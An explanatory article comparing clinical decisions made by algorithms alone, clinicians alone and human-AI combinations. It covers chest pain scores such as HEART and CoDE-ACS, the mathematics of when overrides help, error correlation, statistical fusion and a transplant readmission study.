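# Algorithm, clinician or both: which decisions give better clinical care

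## Three ways to make a clinical decision

A clinical decision is a choice about one patient's care, such as whether to order a test, admit someone to hospital or start a drug. A clinician can make it alone, using training, experience and the usual reference materials. An algorithm can make it alone, if the hospital treats its output as the decision and no clinician can change it. Or both can shape the decision, an arrangement that researchers often call a centaur. The algorithm may be a large AI model or a sum that a nurse does on paper. Researchers have been comparing such tools with clinicians' judgement since the middle of the twentieth century. Which of the three gives patients better care depends partly on the definitions of "centaur" and "better", each of which can mean several things.

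### One patient with chest pain

About 20% of adults who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or another condition caused by a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart muscle (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013, *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment*). Most of the others have a condition that is not life-threatening. Staff record an electrocardiogram (ECG) and measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Then somebody has to decide whether to stop testing or keep the patient for more tests.

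Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues (2015) point out in *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* that unaided clinicians decide by how likely a heart problem seems to them. Poldervaart and colleagues write that usual care in ten Dutch hospitals was based partly on clinical skill, previous experience, published guidelines and "gut feeling".

An algorithm can do the same job by calculating a score. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes one named CoDE-ACS, which turns troponin, age, sex, ECG findings, kidney function and several other measurements into a score from 0 to 100. Doudesis and colleagues tested it on 10,286 patients from seven earlier studies. At arrival, 61% scored below 3, which marks a low probability of heart attack, and 10% scored 61 or more,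 which marks a high one. The researchers meant the score to support clinicians. A hospital would be using the algorithm alone if it discharged everyone below 3, treated everyone at 61 or above and ordered a second troponin test for everyone in between, with no doctor able to object.

### Three forms of centaur

In an *advised clinician* arrangement, the clinician sees the algorithm's output and has the final say. Researchers mostly study this form. It accounted for more than 95% of the human-AI systems covered in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a pooled review of experiments from many fields. A widely used example for chest pain is the HEART score, which stands for History, ECG, Age, Risk factors and Troponin. The clinician gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points and adds them up. In the Dutch trial that Poldervaart and colleagues designed,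 a total of 3 or less came with a recommendation to reassure the patient and send them home, which the doctor could overrule. They call this "directive" use. In "assistive" use, the clinician gets only the predicted risk.

Overrides of this kind are uncommon, but clinicians tend to make them for patients at higher risk. In *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026) examined records from six emergency departments, where clinicians admitted 2,101 of 33,392 patients with low scores (6.3%). Within 30 days, 1.90% of the admitted patients had died, had a heart attack or had a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery, against 0.26% of those sent home. This gap somewhat overstates how well the clinicians identified patients at risk, because admission can itself lead to such a procedure, and procedures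 account for 29 of the 40 events among the admitted. The rate of deaths and heart attacks alone was still about five times as high among admitted patients (11 in 2,101 against 31 in 31,291), though this comparison rests on very few events. About 98% of the admitted patients had none of these events.

In *statistical fusion*, the final decision comes from a formula that combines the clinician's judgement, made independently, with the algorithm's. The HEART score does this to a small degree, because its history item is the clinician's own rating of how suspicious the patient's account sounds, and that rating is added to the total like any other item. In *Performance of computerized self-reported medical history taking and HEAR score*, patients' answers to a computer questionnaire replaced the rating, and the history points depended on whether the pain was central, came on with exertion and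 eased with rest or nitrates. In a fuller fusion, the clinician would estimate the risk before seeing any score, and a model fitted to data from past patients would set the weight given to that estimate.

Under a *division of cases*, a set rule assigns some patients to the algorithm and the others to clinicians. With CoDE-ACS, for example, a hospital could act on the score alone when it is below 3 or is 61 or higher, and leave the remaining 29% of patients to doctors. A second troponin measurement would shrink that middle group to 13%.

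These arrangements can lead to different decisions about the same patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital sends patients home if their risk of a heart attack is below 5%, repeats the troponin test between 5% and 15%, and admits above 15%. For one woman, the algorithm estimates a risk of 2%, but her doctor is worried by how she describes the pain and estimates 20%. She would go home if the algorithm decided alone and be admitted if the doctor did. As an advised clinician, the doctor sees the 2%, only partly trusts it, lowers the estimate to 16% and still admits her. A fusion formula that gives the algorithm a weight of 0.8 and the doctor 0.2 yields 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, so she has a second troponin test. If the hospital discharges everyone whose algorithmic estimate is below 3%, she goes home before the doctor assesses her risk. A study of "AI plus doctor" tests one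 of these three combinations, and its result may not hold for the other two.

### Where the word comes from

Some researchers would call only one of the three a centaur. *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, by Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, reserves the word for statistical fusion. An ordinary model uses a patient's recorded features, *x*, to predict the outcome as *f*(*x*), and a clinician who has not seen that prediction gives an estimate, *l*(*x*). The centaur is a new model, *q*(*x*, *l*(*x*)), which takes the clinician's estimate as one more feature of the patient. *Effective Generative AI*, by Saghafian and Idan (2024), compares a centaur to a merger of two firms rather than a partnership between them. It excludes division of cases, which it calls workload partitioning, from the term. Saghafian co-wrote both papers, so this is closer to one group's usage than to a settled convention.

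Both papers trace the idea to chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, recalled wondering what would happen if human and machine "played as partners". De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) describe what followed in *AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It*. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each with a PC, and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with powerful machines. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for working with their computers.

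Some writers also credit Kasparov with the word "centaur", but the evidence is thin. His own term appears to have been "advanced chess". In a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list titled *centaur / reverse centaur*, O'Toole (2026) reported finding "centaur" in a chess newsgroup from December 2001, where it already seemed to be in use.

The chess teams are an odd precedent for statistical fusion. People consulted the machines and directed their analysis, which is much closer to a clinician advised by an algorithm than to a formula that uses the clinician's opinion as an input. One tournament is also weak evidence for a general claim about either approach.

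### Counting right and wrong decisions

To compare methods, researchers need a reference standard, the test, outcome or expert verdict they use to judge whether a decision was right. For the patients on whom Doudesis and colleagues trained CoDE-ACS, two clinicians independently reviewed all the clinical information and applied an international definition of heart attack, and a third settled disagreements. That definition depends on troponin, which the algorithm also uses, so the algorithm and the reference diagnoses were bound to agree to some extent.

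In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with chest pain, 20 have an acute coronary syndrome by the reference standard. A method either flags each patient for more tests or clears them.

| | Has the syndrome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Cleared | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the method flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the illness whom it clears, here 64 of 80, or 80%. The method is right about 82 of the 100 patients, two more than if it had cleared everybody.

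Moving a single cut-off to raise sensitivity lowers specificity, and vice versa, so CoDE-ACS uses two, a low one for high sensitivity and a high one for high specificity. Ruling out a heart attack in everyone who scored below 3 missed about 27 of the 1,299 heart attacks in the seven-study test, a sensitivity of 97.9%. The high cut-off, a score of 61 or above, had a specificity of 97.1%.

The *AUC*, short for area under the curve, measures how well a score separates ill patients from others without fixing a cut-off. Pairing each of the 20 ill patients in the table with each of the 80 others makes 1,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. If that happens in 1,440 pairs, the AUC is 90%. Guessing would give 50%.

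On this measure CoDE-ACS reached 95% for heart attack. Clinicians' overall impression reached 64% for acute coronary syndrome in a study of 840 patients by Kline and colleagues, described in *Utility of the History and Physical Examination*. The comparison is unfair to clinicians because Kline and colleagues left out the cases easiest for them to spot, which were patients whose ECG showed a heart starved of blood and patients whom the treating doctor thought needed admission. Only 23 of the remaining patients had the syndrome, and the 95% interval for the clinicians' figure runs from 51% to 77%. Clinicians did better than a formula at another hospital, where doctors working without the HEART score picked out many more patients for direct discharge than the score would have, with no loss of safety (*Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*).

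A clinician's judgement can also add useful information to a formula. When Wang and colleagues added the clinician's decision to override to a model that included the HEART score and other patient details, the model's AUC rose from 80% to 83%. This is only weak evidence for fusion, because the clinicians had filled in the score themselves, so their judgement was not independent of it.

### Better than whom?

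A centaur, meaning a person working with an algorithm, can be compared with the person alone or the algorithm alone, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Vaccaro and colleagues use the term *augmentation* when the combination does better than the person alone, and *synergy* when it does better than either alone. One of the experiments in their 2024 review asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the algorithm alone 73%, and people who saw the algorithm's output 69%. AI assistance therefore raised human accuracy by 14 points, but letting people have the final say lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with the algorithm alone. When the same experimenters had people classify pictures of birds, the figures were 81% for people, 73% for the algorithm and 90% for the two together, which is synergy. The difference depends largely on whether the person and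 the algorithm each have information that the other lacks, and whether the combination can use it.

*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* found the same pattern as the hotel example. On five cases, physicians averaged 28.97 points alone and 33.62 with AI, while AI alone averaged 33.80. The paper reports a "116.1% quality improvement" from assistance, but the score rose by 16%. The gap between assisted physicians and AI alone was too small to distinguish from chance, so AI improved the physicians' scores (augmentation), with no sign that the combination beat AI alone (synergy). *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care, did find that the combination performed best. Health professionals rated medical validity highly in an estimated 85.4% of the AI drafts that physicians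 had revised, 64.6% of the physicians' own texts and 53.3% of the AI's. However, drafting an explanation is a different task from choosing a treatment.

Many experiments cannot show synergy because the researchers did not measure the algorithm's performance alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review that covers generative AI, gathered 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI, but only 171 included a result for the AI alone.

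Testing the algorithm alone can be useful even where the law requires human oversight. Some researchers see no need for this test. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, since regulators require human oversight and AI works in a supporting role. Hospitals do face that choice where the law rules out the algorithm alone. But if the algorithm alone would do better than the advised clinician, the oversight rule leads to more wrong decisions, and a study that doesn't test the algorithm alone can't measure how many more. The rule may still be justified for other reasons, such as safety or accountability.

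### From a good judgement to a healthier patient

So far, "better" has meant more accurate judgement. Decisions can also be compared on the quality of the care process, meaning whether the right patients got the right tests and drugs, and on patient outcomes. An improvement on one of these three measures does not necessarily lead to an improvement on the next.

In the RAPIDx AI trial, an algorithm's advice changed the care doctors gave but did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. Researchers randomised 12 emergency departments in South Australia either to give doctors the algorithm's advice on patients with raised troponin or to provide usual care. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) reports results for 3,029 patients. Among patients whom the algorithm did not class as having a heart attack from a ruptured plaque,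 doctors with the advice sent 5% for an invasive scan of the coronary arteries, against about 9% in the other hospitals. Among patients whom it did class that way, 82% received statins, against 68%. Both comparisons treat the algorithm's classification as correct, so they partly measure whether doctors followed its advice. Over six months, 26.0% of patients in the hospitals with the advice died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with heart trouble, against 26.4% in the others. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) puts the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of these events in the two groups, at 0.99, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.14. This is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. Avoiding a needless scan still benefits the patient,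 but it would not be expected to prevent many heart attacks.

*Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* lists two trials of GRACE, a risk score for patients with an acute coronary syndrome. In one, with 2,318 patients, hospitals that used the score treated more people invasively, but outcomes at 12 months were no different. In the other, with 3,050 patients, the score improved neither care nor outcomes.

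Delays elsewhere in the hospital can keep a faster test from shortening a patient's stay. The PRESC1SE-MI trial, reported in 2026 by the laboratory magazine CLP, compared repeating the troponin test after one hour with repeating it after three, across 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals. The one-hour schedule was just as safe, but the median stay in the emergency department was 309 minutes under both. The investigators suspect that patients were waiting for specialists, admission paperwork and beds.

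## When a combination can beat both of its parts

A clinician who accepts every output from the algorithm does exactly as well as the algorithm alone. Only overrides can make the pair better or worse than the algorithm, so the result depends on which cases the clinician overrides.

### The override condition

Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy over all cases, and suppose the clinician overrides a share *r* of them. On the overridden cases, let *h* be the clinician's accuracy and *m* the algorithm's. Overriding gives up the algorithm's right answers on those cases, *rm*, and gains the clinician's, *rh*, so:

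combined accuracy = *a* + *r*(*h* − *m*)

The pair beats the algorithm only if *h* is greater than *m*. The formula does not include the clinician's overall accuracy, so a clinician who is worse than the algorithm on average can still improve on it by overriding it where it does badly. When the decision is yes or no, an override reverses the answer, so one of the two must be right and the condition is that more than half of the overrides are correct. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that this condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the algorithm is the more accurate of the two and the clinician always keeps an answer that both gave.

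In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the algorithm is right on 900 and the unaided clinician on 750. Their errors are independent, so the clinician errs at the same rate whether the algorithm is right or wrong.

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Clinician wrong | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The algorithm and the clinician agree on 700 cases, where there is nothing to override. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance on an algorithm only over cases where the two disagree. If the clinician picked the right answer in all 300 disagreements, the pair would be right on 975 cases, the maximum possible. But the algorithm is right in 225 of those disagreements and the clinician in 75. For the pair to beat the algorithm alone, the clinician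 must therefore override it at more than three times the rate in the 75 cases where it is wrong as in the 225 where it is right.

Suppose the clinician overrides the algorithm in 60% of the 75 cases and 10% of the 225. That gains 45 right answers and loses 22.5 on average, so the pair is right on 922.5 and beats the algorithm. In the formula, *r* is 6.75%, *h* is 67% and *m* is 33%. If the second rate is 30% instead, the clinician still gains 45 right answers but loses 67.5, and the pair is right on 877.5, fewer than the algorithm alone. This second clinician is still twice as likely to override when the algorithm is wrong as when it is right, and does far better with the algorithm than without it, so the result is augmentation without synergy.

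The override rate alone is a poor guide to how accurate people's decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that is right two-thirds of the time and users who follow two-thirds of its recommendations. The users would be right in every case if they rejected only the wrong recommendations, but in only a third of cases if they rejected only correct ones.

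Campagner and colleagues also counted overrides in seven clinical studies, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the algorithm's answer and then made a final decision. In the four studies where the algorithm was more accurate than the clinicians, harmful overrides outnumbered useful ones (238 to 202 for knee scans, for example), and the combination did worse than the algorithm alone. In the other three, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate at first, the combination did better than either the clinicians or the algorithm alone.

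In the four failures, the problem was that clinicians whose first answer was wrong stuck to it 59% to 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages clinicians from correcting it, but their own counts don't fit this explanation. Clinicians in the failures whose first answer was right stuck to it against a wrong algorithm 85% to 91% of the time, more often than in two of the three successes. Five of the seven studies used a simulated algorithm, which may not make the same pattern of errors as a real one.

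The formula counts all errors equally, but hospitals treat some errors as worse than others. In the HEART-score overrides that Wang and colleagues studied, about 98% of the admitted patients had no event, so nearly all of the overrides look wrong. The overrides would still be worth making if missing one event does more harm than about 50 needless admissions and admission prevents that harm.

### When both make the same mistakes

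Independent errors are a generous assumption. A faint shadow on a scan may fool both the doctor and the software. The error correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 when the errors are independent and rises as the two fail on more of the same patients. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use it to calculate how often both are wrong:

share both wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

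Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates (25% and 10% in the example) and *ρ* is the correlation. The next table applies this to the same 1,000 decisions. The last column shows how many times greater the rate of useful overrides must be than the rate of harmful ones.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only clinician right | Only algorithm right | Ceiling | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
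| 0 | 25 | 75 | 225 | 975 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 49 | 199 | 949 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 77 | 23 | 173 | 923 | 7.5 |
| 0.58 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 900 | none is enough |

The clinician who won before, with override rates of 60% and 10%, would still win at a correlation of 0.2, with about 910 right answers, but would lose at 0.4, with about 897.

Guo and colleagues derive a cut-off for the correlation between two parties' errors, above which no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can outperform both parties. In their example, two radiologists who trained at the same institution and are each 75% accurate probably gain nothing from pooling their answers if their errors correlate at 0.8, but could gain at 0.4. The general point is sound, but the numbers are unreliable because the simple formula for the cut-off holds only when both parties are close to 50% accuracy. At 80% accuracy, it gives a cut-off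 of 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Overlap does further harm if the clinician does not notice it. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and an ECG finding that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it raises the chance to 25%. The algorithm uses only the same ECG and also reports 25%. The chance is still 25%, but a doctor who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by three again and arrives at 50%.

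*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker who always makes this mistake. The results depend on the overlap, which is the share of the algorithm's information that the person already has. With low overlap, even a weak algorithm helps. With moderate overlap, a weak algorithm makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one leads to synergy. With high overlap, advice is never the best arrangement, so the person should decide alone until the algorithm is good enough to decide alone. In all three cases, the algorithm alone eventually makes the best decisions if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, including that people never learn to discount information they already had.

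Advice from a model can make people's errors more like the model's, as happened in the experiments behind *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which were not about medicine. An upper limit on combined performance calculated from unaided judgements may therefore be too high for clinicians who see the algorithm's output before forming a view. Making the algorithm err differently from people also looks hard. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models did not meet the conditions for synergy on a range of forecasting tests, and that prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

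### What a formula can get from a clinician

In statistical fusion, a formula rather than the clinician determines how much weight each judgement gets. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) write in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that synergy is well documented when a formula combines independent judgements, but that people who see an AI's output usually do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

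When a disease is rare, two independent opinions can be much more informative than one. In an example from Amin and colleagues, 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and the doctor and the algorithm each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who do not. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, because there are so many healthy people that most flags are false alarms. Two flags raise it to 83%. A hospital that treats only when the disease is more likely than not would treat a patient flagged by both, but would never treat on one opinion alone.

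Dean and colleagues work out how much adding the clinician's estimate to a model reduces its error. Their Theorem 2 concerns linear models, fitted by least squares, and measures error as the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Two leftovers determine the answer:

- *y* − *f*(*x*) is the algorithm's remaining error for a patient, the outcome minus the prediction from the recorded data.
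- *l* − *l̂*(*x*) is the part of the clinician's estimate that the same data cannot predict. To find it, one fits a model of the same form as the algorithm to the clinician's estimates and subtracts its predictions.

The benefit of adding the doctor's estimate depends on *c*, the average across patients of the doctor's extra worry (beyond what the record would suggest) multiplied by the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the risk. If the doctor tends to be more worried about patients whose risk the algorithm underestimates, *c* is positive and the doctor's estimate improves the prediction. If the extra worry is unrelated to the algorithm's errors, *c* is zero and the estimate adds nothing. A negative *c* helps as much as a positive one, because the fitted formula reverses the sign. The formula can therefore improve its predictions with hunches that are reliably wrong, but a doctor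 with such hunches could not use them to choose good overrides.

By the standard least-squares calculation, adding the clinician's estimate lowers the algorithm's mean squared error by *c*²/*s*², where *c* is the covariance between the algorithm's error and the unpredictable part of the clinician's estimate, and *s*² is the variance of that unpredictable part. As a share of the algorithm's mean squared error, the reduction equals the square of the correlation between the same two quantities, so a correlation of 0.3 removes 9%.

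The formula that Dean and colleagues print overstates the gain, because in their proof they use the variance of the clinician's whole estimate where they should use only the variance of the part that the recorded data can't predict. If the recorded data predict half of the variance in clinicians' estimates, the formula gives double the real gain. The error does not change the conditions under which the gain is zero.

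Their Proposition 2 covers three cases. When the clinician and the algorithm always give the same estimate, fusion adds nothing. When the clinician is always right and the algorithm is not, the printed gain equals the variance of the clinician's estimates. This is again too large, since fusion can at most remove all of the algorithm's remaining error. In the third case, both are imperfect, and the gain depends on how large the algorithm's error is and how closely the clinician's estimates track outcomes. Dean and colleagues conclude from this that a clinician need not be very accurate to be useful.

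The conclusion is right, but the third case relies on the convenient assumption that a clinician's estimate is the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to the patient's record. In practice, clinicians read the record, and one who relied on it alone might predict outcomes quite well but still add nothing to an algorithm that had made full use of the same data.

The linear model also gives the clinician's opinion one fixed weight for all patients, even if the opinion is informative about some of them and useless for the rest. And "unpredictable" means unpredictable by a linear model. If a doctor knows that very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, and the algorithm can only fit a straight line, the doctor's estimate will help, but so would a better algorithm without the doctor.

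The theorem also doesn't guarantee better predictions for new patients. Adding any feature to a least-squares model, even a coin toss, cannot increase its error on the data used to fit it. But with few patients, the weight fitted to that feature may be mostly noise, and predictions for new patients may get worse. The same caution applies to Dean and colleagues' Theorem 1, under which their centaur is never worse than a weighted average of the two predictions.

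Their own study of transplant patients does not fit the theorem well. The centaur received imitations of the clinicians' estimates, which a linear formula calculated from recorded data. In a linear model, such imitations have no unpredictable part, so they can add nothing.

### Patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart

Before combining clinicians with algorithms, a hospital could check whether its clinicians have any information that its algorithms lack. Theorem 2 provides a way to check this for one linear model. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a test that covers a whole class of models at once.

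An algorithm cannot distinguish between patients if it uses only recorded data and those data are identical. A doctor who can must be using something else, perhaps how ill each patient looks. This is hard to test because few patients have identical data. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) matched 2,893 patients who had bleeding in the gut on nine recorded items and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Grouping patients by their score on a standard risk scale makes the groups larger, but then the test shows only whether doctors add information beyond that one score.

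Algorithmic indistinguishability is a compromise between the two. The researcher chooses a class of models, *F*, that a hospital could use, then sorts patients into groups within which no model in the class is much help in predicting outcomes. Formally, for every model *f* in *F*, the covariance between its predictions and the outcomes within the group must be no larger than a small number, *α*. Patients in a group may have quite different records, as long as the differences don't help any of the models predict outcomes. For the bleeding patients, this method produced seven groups when *F* was all decision trees up to three levels deep.

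The researcher then checks whether clinicians' judgements predict outcomes within each group. For example, a group might have 200 patients, 40 of whom have a bad outcome. No model in the class can do much better than giving everyone a 20% risk, which has a mean squared error of 0.16. Doctors flag 100 of the patients, and 30 of those have the bad outcome, compared with 10 of the others. Predicting 30% for the flagged patients and 10% for the rest cuts the error to 0.15. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement over every model in the class is at least four times the square of the covariance between judgements and outcomes, minus 2*α*. Here the covariance is 0.05, so the first term is 0.01, which equals the improvement in the example. In a group where doctors' judgements do not vary with outcomes, the fitted formula gives them no weight.

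A clinician's judgement can pass this test and still be a poor reason to override an algorithm. In their chest X-ray study, Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms at spotting a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 images. All eight algorithms flagged the same 148 patients, so they could not separate the ill from the healthy within that group, though the radiologists partly could. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition. They also imply that the first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 who did not have it, but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106 who did. Letting that radiologist decide would have given one more correct answer across the 148 patients. Another radiologist would also have added one, and the third would have given nine fewer.

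The first radiologist's opinion was more useful as an input to a formula. A patient in that group had a 72% chance of a collapsed lung, which dropped to 49% if this radiologist saw none. That could justify another test. The reference standard in this study was a majority vote of five other radiologists looking at the same images, which may have favoured the radiologists being tested over the software.

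A positive result also depends on the class of models considered, because a model outside that class, or a new one with access to doctors' notes, might capture the information the doctors were using. The method also assumes that the doctor's judgement does not affect the outcome, but a decision to admit a patient can. In the bleeding study, where physicians' decisions remained informative, different specialists made the later treatment decisions, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

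### When to divide the cases

In a division of cases, a rule, rather than the clinician, chooses which cases go to the clinician. If it sends a share *r* of patients, the override formula still gives an accuracy of *a* + *r*(*h* − *m*), with *h* and *m* now measured on those patients.

The algorithm in the earlier example is right on 900 cases out of 1,000. Suppose a rule can pick out 100 patients for whom the algorithm is right only 50 times and the clinician 70. Sending those patients to the clinician raises the total to 920. With independent errors, the advised clinician who made too many harmful overrides got 877.5 right, and the better one got 922.5. Dividing the patients works better than advising the clinician when the rule is better than the clinician at finding patients for whom the algorithm is often wrong. But nobody catches the algorithm's errors among the other 900 patients,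 and the clinician gets no help with the 100.

Sending clinicians the cases in which the algorithm is least confident helps only if they do better than the algorithm on those cases, which may be hard for everyone. If the algorithm would be right on 60 of the 100 patients sent over and the clinician on 55, dividing the cases lowers the total number of correct decisions from 900 to 895. Whoever writes the rule needs to know how well clinicians do on the same cases, as well as where the algorithm is weak.

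In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), combining people with an AI raised accuracy only from the AI's 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78%. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence could not be used to identify those items. Where its confidence was low, the AI was right 37.7% of the time, but unaided people were right only 28.4% of the time.

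Knowing the average accuracy of the clinician and the algorithm is not enough either. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved in 2025 that, outside some restrictive conditions, no method of combining two sets of predictions is guaranteed to beat both without information about how the two vary together. A hospital therefore needs data on past patients that include the clinician's independent judgement, the algorithm's output and the outcome. The data must cover the kinds of patients whom the rule would leave to the algorithm, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the clinician would have done better. The hospital could, for example, sort indistinguishable patients into groups, then ask for a doctor's opinion in the groups where doctors' judgements predict outcomes and follow the score in the rest.

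Doctors sometimes divide the cases informally by ignoring a score for certain kinds of patients. In an example from Alur, Raghavan and Shah, one physician ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The first physician needs the score that makes the fewest errors on patients without high blood pressure, while the second needs the one that makes the fewest errors on patients under 65. These may be different algorithms, and neither is necessarily the most accurate over all patients. Alur and colleagues show that a single score can come close to the best for both physicians if their reasons for ignoring it are simple enough to model.

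## Readmission after transplant surgery: a study of all three

Dean and colleagues tested statistical fusion on transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, comparing it with an algorithm alone and with clinicians. Each method predicted, at discharge, which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Hospitals mostly rely on clinicians to predict this, but Lee, Hogan and colleagues note in *Clinician Prediction of Early Readmission Among Kidney and Liver Transplant Recipients* that nobody knew how accurate clinicians' predictions were.

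### Building the fusion

The records covered 1,537 people who received a first transplant between September 2015 and December 2018. Of these, 1,037 received a kidney, 364 a liver and 136 a heart. In total, 353 (23%) were readmitted within 30 days.

The researchers first trained an algorithm on three-quarters of the patients and tested it on the rest, repeating this over five random splits. Its inputs included details of the donor and recipient, laboratory results, insulin treatment and blood glucose readings. Of the six kinds of model they tried, the best was boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

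The researchers then surveyed 38 clinicians from the hospital's transplant and endocrinology departments. Twenty-six were doctors and 12 were advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners. Each clinician assessed up to five patients from the test data, using the same recorded information as the algorithm. They chose a 10-point band for the patient's risk, such as 30–40%, and answered questions about their reasons. They then saw the algorithm's figure and chose a band again. This produced 125 assessments of 83 patients.

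Eighty-three patients are far too few to train a fusion, so in the third step Dean and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the clinicians' first answers and used it to estimate what the clinicians would have said about all 1,537 patients. The formula's six inputs are age, body mass index, creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), average glucose on the last day, history of diabetes, and HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months. Its estimates differed from the clinicians' real answers by an average of 11 percentage points.

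With the published weights, a 56-year-old without diabetes whose other values are typical of the group has an estimated readmission risk of about 21%. A body mass index ten points higher adds 8 percentage points. A history of diabetes adds less than 2 percentage points, although clinicians listed it among their five main reasons in more than half of cases. The two blood sugar measures probably account for some of its effect.

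Finally, the researchers built the fusion model by adding the formula's output to each patient's record as another input and retraining the boosted trees.

| Method | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model of clinicians' judgement | 57.1% | 75.6% |
| Algorithm alone | 84.0% | 86.8% |
| Fusion | 86.4% | 88.1% |

The fusion scored highest on both measures. The imitation clinicians did little better than guessing, and their accuracy was slightly below the 77% from predicting that no patient would be readmitted. The real clinicians' first answers had a similar AUC, 55.0%, on the patients they assessed.

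### What could the clinicians have added?

The algorithm already used all six of the formula's inputs. Anyone with a patient's record can calculate the imitation estimate without asking a clinician, so the fusion used no information about any patient that the algorithm didn't already have.

To make the comparison fair, Dean and colleagues gave the clinicians exactly the same information as the algorithm. The clinicians never met the patients, so they had little chance to add anything the algorithm lacked. On a ward, a clinician might notice that a patient looks frail or doesn't understand the drug schedule. Survey participants said the data lacked information on support at home, adherence to medication and social circumstances. The study therefore leaves out the main reason to expect a clinician to improve on an algorithm, and it may understate both what clinicians can do alone and what combining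 the algorithm with real judgements could gain.

Dean and colleagues nevertheless attribute the improvement to complementary information, citing the near-zero correlation (0.015) between the imitation estimates and the algorithm's predictions. But an input can be nearly uncorrelated with a model's output and still contain nothing new. Body mass index, for example, might correlate just as weakly with the predictions, but adding a second copy of it would add no information.

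A real gain is better explained by how decision trees work. A tree splits patients on one input at a time, such as whether body mass index is above 30. To identify people whose age, weight and blood sugar are all moderately high, it needs a series of splits, each leaving fewer patients to learn from. With a ready-made weighted sum of these inputs, it needs only one split. Since there were only about 1,150 patients to train on, this could improve predictions. The clinicians would then have contributed a useful way to combine the data, which the algorithm could have learned without them from enough patients. Theorem 2 does not cover this case, because boosted trees are not a linear model.

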